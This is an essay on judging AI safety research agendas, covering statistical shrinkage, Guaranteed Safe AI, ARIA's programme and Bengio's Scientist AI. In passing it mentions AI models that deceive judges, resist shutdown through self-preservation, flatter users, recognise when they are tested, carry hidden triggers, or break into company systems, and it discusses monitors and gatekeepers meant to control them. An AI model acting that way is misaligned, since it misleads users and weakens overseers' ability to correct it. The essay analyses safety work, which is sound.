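Most of this value comes from studying the agenda. Learning only the agenda's true score would be worth 4.9 points, while learning only the true score of the method in use would be worth 1.4, because testers already know that score fairly well. Research rarely reveals an exact score, but a trial that measured the agenda with an error of 10 would still be worth about 3.8 points. The cost of the research must be subtracted from these figures, which also assume that the chooser can still switch when the results arrive.

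A company deciding what to release this month should therefore slightly prefer the method in use, while a funder looking at the same two rows has good reason to pay for work on the research agenda.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The example used the same average for established methods and for agendas, which favors agendas if most of them never produce anything usable. It also assumed the advocates were unbiased. If they tend to overstate by a known amount, the evaluator should subtract that amount from x before shrinking. The table varies the assumptions about the agenda and keeps the method in use at 49.

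| Assumption about agendas | Corrected score | Chance of being better | Value of learning both scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 40, spread 15, no optimism | 48 | 47% | 5.2 |
| Average 50 | 56 | 69% | 2.9 |
| Average 30 | 40 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Advocates overstate by 20 | 44 | 36% | 3.5 |
| Average 30, and advocates overstate by 20 | 36 | 18% | 1.4 |
| Spread 30 | 60 | 69% | 4.3 |

An average of just over 41 would put the agenda ahead, so the ranking in the original example is fragile. The value of learning is more robust, since it stays above one point in every row, and it is largest where the two options are closest.

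Correcting a projection that is 20 points too high lowers the agenda's estimate by only 4 points, because the formula gives the projection one fifth of the weight and the average four fifths. Lowering the average by 10 points lowers the estimate by 8. People who argue about whether an agenda would score 80 or 60 may therefore be spending their effort on the less important number.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well people predict which research ideas will work. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, which took about 100 hours on average. A language model had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work began, and other reviewers scored the finished projects, both from 1 to 10. The average effectiveness score for the model's ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1. The average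 for the human ideas fell only from 4.83 to 4.78, so reviewers hadn't overrated them on average. Yet scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Projections that aren't optimistic on average can still be a poor guide to which idea is best, which is why the formula needs e as well as a correction for bias.

Experts also did badly at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 researchers 45 pairs of ideas from published papers on topics that included alignment, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, though their true accuracy could be somewhat higher because the test had only 45 pairs. A language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs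 got 64.4% on the same test, so the outcomes were partly predictable. All these ideas took months to test at most, and agendas that need a decade are presumably harder to judge.

The clearest measurement of advocates' optimism comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and inventors of alternatives have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, the best was about 1.1 times as fast. Many of the earlier papers had compared a carefully tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used setup, changing a single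 setting made AdamW twice as fast.

Those papers gave the method in use less care than the new methods they compared it with, which made the new methods look better than they were. The new methods were still better, though, and cutting the time to train a large model by a tenth saves a lot of money. Someone who dismissed every claim as hype would have missed that saving.

### The optimizer's curse

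In decision theory, an "optimizer" is a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that such a person should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. An option may rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high by chance, and choosing the highest estimate favours both.

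Their simplest case has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. On the protection scale, where projections have an error of 30, the highest projection for three agendas that all truly score 40 would average 65 or 66. The overestimate also grows with the number of candidates. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 agendas relevant to one problem, the difficulty of specifying human values. If all 24 truly scored 40 and their errors were independent, the highest projection would average about 98, and a funder who didn't know about the other 23 would think the problem was nearly solved.

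The ceiling of 100 would lower that figure slightly, and the errors of real agendas are unlikely to be independent. If all 24 rested on the same mistaken assumption about future AI, for example, the chosen agenda's projection would owe less to luck, but all the projections would be too high.

Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse but don't remove it. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, when the three true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, a chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. For agendas with an error of 30, true scores of 20, 50 and 80 would be this far apart.

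The curse also affects methods in use, since developers usually choose them from several candidates. But with an error of 5 points, the best-looking of three equally good methods would be overrated by only about 4 points.

Shrinkage is the standard remedy. Each corrected estimate is the average true score of methods with that raw estimate, so someone who chooses the method with the highest corrected estimate has no reason to expect disappointment. The estimate for that method will often be wrong, but it will be too low as often as too high. This works only if m, s and e are about right.

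### Which option to examine first

A funder with a limited budget also has to decide where to look first. Martin Weitzman solved a version of this, which he called Pandora's problem, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, and pays for every box she opens. When she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found.

In Weitzman's example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop one or both of two technologies. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. The organisation should still develop omega first, even though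 alpha is cheaper, faster, safer and better on average. The best plan that begins with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that begins with alpha.

The margin is small, but the reason for it applies generally. If omega yields a saving of 240, the search ends at once, and if it fails, the organisation can still develop alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains a similar example in terms of the information gained. A searcher who opened the safer box first would then open the riskier one whatever she found, so the first result could not change her next step.

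Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price, the reward already in hand that would make Pandora indifferent between stopping and opening that box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she holds a reward that exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Without interest, the expected excess of a box's reward over its reservation price z equals the cost of opening the box. In the example with interest, the reservation price is 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. How far a reward falls below z makes no difference, because Pandora never has to keep a bad reward.

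Suppose that studying either option thoroughly costs the equivalent of one point on the protection scale. The agenda's reservation price is then about 62 and the reservation price of the method in use is about 51, even though the agenda has the lower corrected estimate. A funder who followed the rule would study the agenda first.

In Weitzman's model, Pandora must open a box before taking what is in it, but a company can keep its current method without studying it further. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, added this option and found that it can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop. In the worked example, a company with this option should study the agenda fully only if the study costs less than 4.9 points.

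Weitzman also warned that his rule does not readily generalise. It leaves out research that a funder can abandon halfway, several projects running at once, and aversion to risk, all of which matter in AI safety. The most dangerous assumption to carry over is that bad outcomes do not affect a project's ranking. It holds only if the study would reveal a bad method before anyone relies on it, and OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update show that a study can miss the fault. In a footnote, Weitzman noted that his discount factor could also represent the risk that an investigation ends in a catastrophic accident. That risk moves a project down the order, so a safety proposal that can be tested only by building a dangerous system loses some of the advantage its uncertainty gives it.

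### Where the average could come from

All of this depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI safety agendas. According to the blog Coverage Critic (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the adjustment straightforward. GiveWell recommended the same adjustment but thought people could rarely make it with an explicit calculation. An evaluator could compare a charity that treats children for worms with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and GiveWell had no figures for any of these groups. Even BeerAdvocate, which knew its average exactly, gave no reason for adding ten average reviews rather than one or a hundred. GiveWell believed the site had once added more, and that little-known beers overtook the popular ones when it reduced the number.

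One solution is to estimate m and s from a large group of similar cases. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Medicine has enough data to do it well. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) collected 23,747 randomised trials. They found that a result that barely reaches statistical significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7, and that shrinkage based on the whole collection largely removes the exaggeration.

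*New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients to measure how often new medical treatments succeed. It included only groups of trials registered at or before the start, so that unpublished failures could not drop out of the count. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, a success rate that had not changed in half a century. Few did much better, and on average new treatments reduced the odds or rate of the main bad outcome by about 9% and the death rate by about 5%.

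A pessimist could cite much lower figures. Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018) covers more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. Of the industry programmes that began Phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, 13.8% led to an approved drug. The rate was 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Counting the same records with a method closer to that of earlier studies gave 6.9% overall.

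The two studies are compatible because they start counting at different points. Most treatments that reach a randomised comparison with an established one have already survived earlier tests, while a programme entering Phase 1 has most of its tests ahead of it. The success rate also varies with the definition of success and the trial's sponsor. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reports that in a set of American cancer trials, 24% of results significantly favoured the new treatment, but the researchers preferred it in 41% of comparisons. An earlier analysis that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite found that trials favoured the new treatment 74% of the time when companies paid for them, and 56% when governments or charities did.

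An agenda with only a paper and a few small experiments looks more like a programme entering Phase 1, or one at an earlier stage. That suggests a low m. It also suggests a different calculation, because a bell curve is a poor description of a project that either works or yields nothing. Suppose the agenda has a 13.8% chance of reaching its projected 80 and otherwise scores 0. Its average score is only 11, so no company should rely on it untested. But a funder who learns the outcome before choosing gains 31 points over the method in use if the agenda works, and loses only the cost of the research if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.138 × 31, or about 4.3 points, not far below the 5.2 in the original example. It would be about 1.1 points at the success rate for cancer drugs and about 10.4 at the rate for vaccines.

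There are good reasons to doubt that these medical rates apply to AI safety. Doctors may ethically put patients into a randomised trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better. This pushes the success rate towards a half, and no such rule governs which safety agendas get written. Drug developers can measure survival, and a regulator decides what counts as success, while AI researchers disagree about what a safe model is. The human body also stays much the same from one decade to the next, whereas a safety method might work on this year's models and fail on more capable ones, so an approval rate for drugs could overstate how often an agenda delivers lasting protection. On the other hand, a failed drug seldom becomes part of a treatment, while a safety agenda that misses its goal may still produce a tool that developers add to the methods they already use.

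## Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI set against current training

The research agenda in the worked example had a projected score of 80 with an error of 30, and shrinkage removed its whole lead. Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI hope to supply a conditional guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system is safe provided that stated assumptions hold. This seems to need no such adjustment, because a correct proof has no margin of error, but an evaluator can accept every line of the proof and still doubt the assumptions.

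### A proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of proposals that share three parts, the first two of which are mathematical. The safety specification describes which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification. It produces either a proof certificate that outsiders can audit or a weaker assurance, such as an upper bound on the chance of a violation.

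Suppose an AI plans routes for delivery drones. The specification might require the chance of striking a person to stay below one in ten million per flight. The world model would cover how the drone responds to its motors, how hard the wind can blow and where people may be standing. The AI proposes a route, and the drone can fly only if the verifier can prove that the route meets the specification under all the conditions the model allows. This doesn't require proving anything about the neural network that proposed the route.

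Companies now check their models mostly by having testers look for bad behaviour and fixing what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can miss a serious fault, and that somebody could plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without knowing it. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the system will meet situations like the tested ones. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, they write, its failure rate on the same roads is probably below one in a million miles. (The rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a million at 95% confidence.) The inference fails if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars.

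This is a sound objection to anyone who claims that testing guarantees safety. But it favours Guaranteed Safe AI only if the assumptions behind a world model are safer than those behind a test, and the paper's comparison with bridges doesn't settle that. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But people know the modern rate because they counted collapses. Bridge builders had a long record of use as well as theory, and nobody has such a record for a formally verified general-purpose AI.

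### What the critics and the reply get right

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, responds to two critics. It quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in which Dickson argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, which reached Mars with formally verified software. The verification guaranteed only that the onboard program would run as its designers intended. It did not cover the physics of the landing, and a short circuit or faulty transistor could still have stopped the program.

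The other critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a world model and a verifier only move the original problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time listing the threats that worry them and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

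The reply concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 49. A sound overapproximation is a model that includes everything the real system might do, and usually much that it never will. Anything the verifier proves for every case in the model therefore also holds for the real system. Such a model also doesn't need a complete measurement of starting conditions, which Dickson had thought necessary.

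The drone's modeller can therefore assume that gusts stay below 60 km/h and require a route that is safe in any such wind, without having to forecast the wind. If she raises the limit to 150 km/h to be surer of covering every real gust, the verifier may find no safe route, and the drone can't fly. Whichever limit she chooses, she has to justify it with weather records, which are the same kind of empirical evidence that testers use.

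Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the problem has moved. Moving it can still be worthwhile, because a limit on wind speed is much easier to check than the behaviour of a neural network. The equivalent for a chatbot that advises millions of people is less clear. The modeller would need reliable limits on how people react to what they read, and nobody knows how to state them. The reply's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But the reply acknowledges that the simulation had no certified limit on its error, so it is evidence that rough models are useful, not that anyone can derive guarantees from them.

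Dickson also complains that advocates talk about failure rates of 0% when they could at most produce estimates. The reply calls this a false choice and describes several strengths of guarantee. A verifier might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, or only that its estimate would approach a correct bound if the computer ran long enough. The 2024 definition includes all of these, so Dickson's complaint fits only the more ambitious claims. But the weakest guarantee doesn't show how far the estimate is from the correct bound when somebody stops the computer. An evaluator who accepts that as a guarantee should not dismiss a careful statistical test as a mere estimate.

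Dickson also argues that guarantees will cover only short periods, and the reply has a good answer. Engineers can pair an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier then only needs to show that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced controller won't put the system in a state from which the cautious one can't recover. For example, a drone's planner could take any route as long as the backup controller could land the drone from every point along it.

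Some of the criticism applies to a different design. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, but a verifier that checks only proposed actions avoids much of this difficulty. He also ridicules a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he says would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That objection succeeds against the specification "safe for humans", but a machine that refuses any sequence on a list of known pathogens requires far less knowledge of biology, although it gives no protection against unlisted pathogens.

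The reply's most general defence is that every plan for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that Guaranteed Safe AI at least makes them explicit. This is a fair request for equal treatment. An agenda shouldn't be judged more harshly because publishing its assumptions makes them easier to criticise, just as a company shouldn't be judged more harshly because better monitoring reveals more of its failures. But that doesn't mean the two sets of assumptions are equally good. People test the assumptions behind current training every day, often by accident, while most of those behind a world model of human society remain untested.

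The two sides disagree less about funding than their titles suggest. The reply claims only that the agenda deserves serious investment. Hatfield-Dodds says that formal verification belongs in a portfolio of approaches, but he objects to papers that promise too much. Neither says that a company should rely on a world model of society this year.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, and became director of its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's programme and funding pages, both titled *Safeguarded AI*, give the budget as £59 million. The original plan had a strand for mathematical tools, one for machine learning, and one for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. Under the machine-learning strand, ARIA intended to give £18 million, nearly a third of the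 budget, to a single non-profit organisation.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that strand shortly before applications for the main award closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no winner. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

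Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, wrote its revised thesis, published in May 2026. Dalrymple remains an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools. The hope in the first thesis was that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". She now thinks an international agreement of that kind is less likely to come in time to matter. The programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems.

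ARIA adds that fast progress falsified its hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the models behind it, so anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper.

ARIA never tested whether a gatekeeper can control a powerful general-purpose system, so none of this shows that the agenda's technical approach fails. ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because others were likely to do much of it anyway, and their work should make the technical goal easier to reach. The forecasts that went wrong were about politics and about who would have access to strong models. These errors mean that a working gatekeeper would do less good than expected, but they don't show that building one is impossible. The change isn't a success for the agenda either, because there has been no progress on the hard part, modelling the world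 well enough.

The new direction brings the programme closer to its critics. Dickson's lander shows that proofs about software can work, and Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, though he denies that this can replace work on AI safety. In an American defence programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, and has a central team of attackers try to break each result. If the attackers succeed, the agenda will have recorded failures of its own, with stated assumptions that others can check. If they fail, that will be good evidence that the approach works for software, but much weaker evidence that it can keep a general-purpose AI from harming people.

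Ammann also lists an open question that complicates any contrast with current training. AI agents are expected to write most of the programme's models and proofs, but how much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A verifier can reject a false proof regardless of who wrote it, but it can't detect that a specification has left something out. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The agenda therefore depends partly on existing alignment methods continuing to work.

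### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was one of Dalrymple's co-authors in 2024. He now directs research at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit developing Scientist AI. In a May 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said that writing a formula for harm was essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. He proposes describing harm in ordinary language instead and letting the system remain uncertain about what the words cover. If an action is harmful on one reading and harmless on another, the system's estimate of harm will fall in between, often high enough to block the action.

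Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a formal argument for its safety. The design centres on a neural network, the Predictor, that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". Nearly all ordinary text counts as claims, while measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts. If somebody claims on a web page in the data that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it, which includes estimating whether the Earth is flat. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on all the data.

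Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the same Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The paper calls this check the guardrail.

The design depends on consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people act on its answers. Suppose developers are building a program to forecast share prices and keep whichever version is most accurate over the next month. They may favour a version whose forecasts move the market in the predicted direction. Scoring versions only on last year's prices avoids this, because influencing people can't improve a version's score. Bengio thinks older proposals for question-answering AI did not account for this problem. A system with a lasting reward for accurate predictions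 might prefer a world that is easier to predict, such as one without people.

The formal definition uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if, for any such relabelling, it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version in the same way. In the paper's example, a number drifts up or down at random, and published predictions can nudge it. A Predictor that is symmetric between up and down can't steer the number towards +10 from every starting point, because any pull towards +10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer towards zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on whether enough suitable symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical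 caveat that they do not analyse.

### What the safety bound says

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit. The theorem states that at any point in training

chance of having a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R sorts all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest dangerous share, among randomly initialised networks, in any band, so a single band with a large share is enough to spoil the bound. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too.

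If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion with the same R, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, so their case depends on the reasons to expect both to be small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the system monitors a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 healthy users to harm them all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not assume independence. The number is still a poor guide to intuition, since neural networks often make the same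 mistake everywhere at once, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. The paper argues that such a broad error would be penalized heavily during training and would put the Predictor in a worse band. That makes the error less likely to survive training, but R also covers the worse bands.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training includes no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if whatever makes a network dangerous accompanies something that training rewards. The argument also requires the starting assumptions and the data to be neutral, and the ideal reasoner itself to be safe when deployed behind the guardrail.

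The theorem covers only danger from the Predictor's own hidden goals, not errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on it. It also measures harm by the ideal reasoner's estimates, so a danger that the data give no reason to expect doesn't count.

Because of these limits, the theorem does not cover some of the recorded failures of current models. It excludes misuse, such as users talking a chatbot out of its rules, and it excludes agents with tools, such as the Claude models that got into real companies' systems. Flattery is the failure closest to its subject, because a training process that never rewards approval has no direct reason to produce it. A grant officer who compared the whole public record of preference training with this bound would be counting many kinds of failure against one side and only one kind against the other.

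### Tests, versions and a missing prototype

Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claim that R is small by training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it. Other tests would check whether the system gives the same answer to rephrased or translated versions of a question, and whether it keeps claims separate from facts.

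None of this has produced a public prototype. When Bengio was asked in May whether LawZero could quickly train a rough version, he said that this was exactly the plan. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case in July, refers to future experiments but reports none. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

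In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described several versions that he might build. The proof does not cover them equally.

| Version | Its use | Does the 2026 proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing large model, fine-tuned with the new method | Competent and fairly cheap | No, the guarantee is lost |
| Small model trained from scratch | Fair comparison with an ordinary model of the same size | Only if it meets all the conditions |
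| Large Predictor trained from scratch | Guardrail for other companies' agents | Only if it meets all the conditions |
| Agent built on the Predictor | Competitor to today's AI agents | No, outside the paper's scope |

An advocate can easily combine the price in the top row, the proof in the third and the usefulness in the last, but no single system in the table has all three. Bengio is working on a similar proof for the agent, and the last row will change if he succeeds.

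LawZero plans to compare a small Scientist AI with an open model of the same size, trained on the same data. This is a good comparison because it avoids the fault of those optimizer papers that gave the established method less care. However, most of the open models the team has tried score lower on standard tests after any further training, probably because their makers had trained them too closely to those tests. A small drop in a fine-tuned Scientist AI's score might therefore have nothing to do with the new method.

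### Bengio's case against current training

Bengio argues that both stages of current training create goals nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up the human drive for self-preservation, and a model that learns to please people may learn to deceive them. He compares companies' patching of the resulting faults to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. The newest models can often tell when somebody is testing them, so a patch may appear to work when it doesn't. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written after the break-ins of summer 2026, he argues that people should ask why the incidents happened before deciding how to respond.

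He is more careful than many critics of current training. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, can guarantee that the current approach will fail. He objects that even a 1% chance of disaster is too much. That objection is about whether current methods are adequate, and it would hold even if Scientist AI turned out to be useless. He also wants both lines of work to continue, because with so much at stake it would be foolish to put all the money into one.

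The comparison becomes uneven when Bengio describes early versions of his own system. He said a rough first model would probably not satisfy the conditions of the proof, but was "probably fine". Wiblin had just remarked that it would be a lot better than what we have, and Bengio agreed. Neither had any results to support this. Without the proof, a rough Scientist AI is just another monitor, and finding out whether it beats existing monitors requires testing both on the same cases. It is still reasonable to expect it to help because, as Wiblin also argued, a monitor built in a different way is less likely to share the faults of the model it checks. But that argument applies to any sufficiently different monitor, with or without a proof.

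At another point Bengio overstated a fault of current models, saying they would start calling the Earth flat if they read that claim often enough. Wiblin replied that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, except when a model is playing a character, and moved to the better-supported claim that models absorb biases most people hold.

Wiblin's main objection was about priorities. Suppose reckless development carries a 50% risk of disaster and patching the worst faults would cut it to 10%. The patches would then remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect replacement could remove only 10 more. Bengio answered that going to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, but that is the wrong scale for counting expected disasters. A better reply is that the replacement would remove only 10 points if the patches work, but 50 if they fail. If the two outcomes are equally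 likely, that averages 30 points, or 3 if the replacement has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in time and working. Cutting the risk of a global disaster by three points would justify a great deal of research, but it wouldn't justify neglecting the patches.

Other critics doubt that the system could be both safe and useful. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that appears to address an earlier version of the proposal, points out that a pure predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. It also argues that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone, so a system that never acts will fall behind those that do. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede their effects. Bengio answers that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and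 what happened next, and that an agent built on top of it could choose informative experiments under the guardrail's supervision. His answer largely meets the objection about learning, but it relies on the agent, for which he has not yet published a proof.

LawZero's announcement describes the system as the ideal way to monitor advanced AI, but also states that the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". Readers who remember the theorem but not these caveats will be as badly informed as Rickover's audiences were about reactors.

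### How much to discount a conditional guarantee

Let p be the chance that all of a proof's assumptions hold, and let ε be the greatest risk of harm that the proof allows when they do. Harm can happen while the assumptions are true, with a probability of at most p·ε. It can also happen while at least one of them is false, with a probability of at most 1 − p, even if a false assumption always leads to harm. Adding the two gives

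P(harm) ≤ p·ε + (1 − p)

If five independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. However small ε is, the proof alone can't guarantee a risk below about 41%.

This figure is an upper bound because it counts every failed assumption as causing harm, when most do little damage. To make a forecast, an evaluator has to estimate how often a failure would lead to harm. The last column below uses an assumed rate of one in twenty, with ε close to zero.

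| Chance that each of five independent assumptions holds | Chance that all hold (p) | Ceiling on risk | Forecast if 1 failure in 20 causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 67% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 59% | 41% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 95% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

For the proof alone to meet Bengio's standard of less than a 1% chance of disaster, each of the five assumptions would have to be about 99.8% certain. A sharper theorem would hardly help. If each assumption is 90% certain, lowering ε from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the ceiling on the chance of disaster by about 0.06 percentage points, while raising the certainty of each assumption to 95% reduces it by 18 points.

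A proof that puts a high ceiling on risk can still be valuable. Someone who put the risk at 3% before seeing the proof has no reason to raise her estimate to 41%. If she thought the risk was the same whether or not the proof's assumptions held, the proof removes the risk in cases where they hold, and her estimate drops to about 1.2%. She should expect a smaller improvement if the assumptions are most likely to fail in the situations that were already dangerous.

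If the five assumptions tend to hold or fail together, p could be as high as 90%, and if their failures never overlap, it could be as low as 50%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The safety case for Scientist AI has roughly five such premises: that dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, that training doesn't concentrate on them, that training is consequence-invariant, that the data and starting assumptions are neutral, and that the ideal reasoner is safe behind the guardrail. These premises aren't independent, because consequence invariance is the main reason to expect that training won't concentrate on dangerous Predictors. Even if all five were true, the bound would cover only harm from hidden goals.

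Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI can lower the ceiling without better assumptions. The reply to the critics recommends a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. If the monitor caught four out of five failed assumptions in time, the ceiling would fall from 41% to about 8%. But that figure assumes that the monitor detects failures soon enough and that the backup is safe, and an evaluator should discount those assumptions too.

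The same formula applies to testing. Three million clean trials put a model's failure rate below about one in a million, provided that the trials resemble real use and that testers would recognise a failure. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and the two are independent, the upper bound on the risk in a single use is about 19%. Experience is why nobody believes that a fifth of chatbot conversations end in harm. Developers' assumptions about their tests have failed publicly several times, and people could see the consequences. In April 2025, for instance, a chatbot flattered its users for a few days. Evaluators have no comparable experience with a verified gatekeeper or a Scientist AI, so they have to guess how much harm a false assumption would do. They also have to guess about current training when the harm in question is a catastrophe that no AI system has yet caused.

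## What preference training had shown when it was adopted

The engineer in the invented conversation would not fund work on provable safety until someone had proved something about a model as large as his company's. Preference training was once a research agenda too, and papers published between 2017 and 2022 record what it could do at each stage. Its developers had good evidence that it made models more useful, but almost none about how well it would work on a model that deceives its judges or on tasks its judges can't assess.

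### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out to teach software agents tasks for which nobody had written down a score. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learned from these choices to score behaviour, and the agent learned to raise its score. If the predictor gave two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the person was supposed to prefer the first with probability

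e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A clip that scores one point more than its rival should therefore win about 73% of the time. To allow for mistakes, the researchers also assumed that people answer one comparison in ten at random. This is sensible for the occasional errors of a tired judge, but if the agent fooled a judge in the same way every time, the predictor would learn that mistake as if it were a preference.

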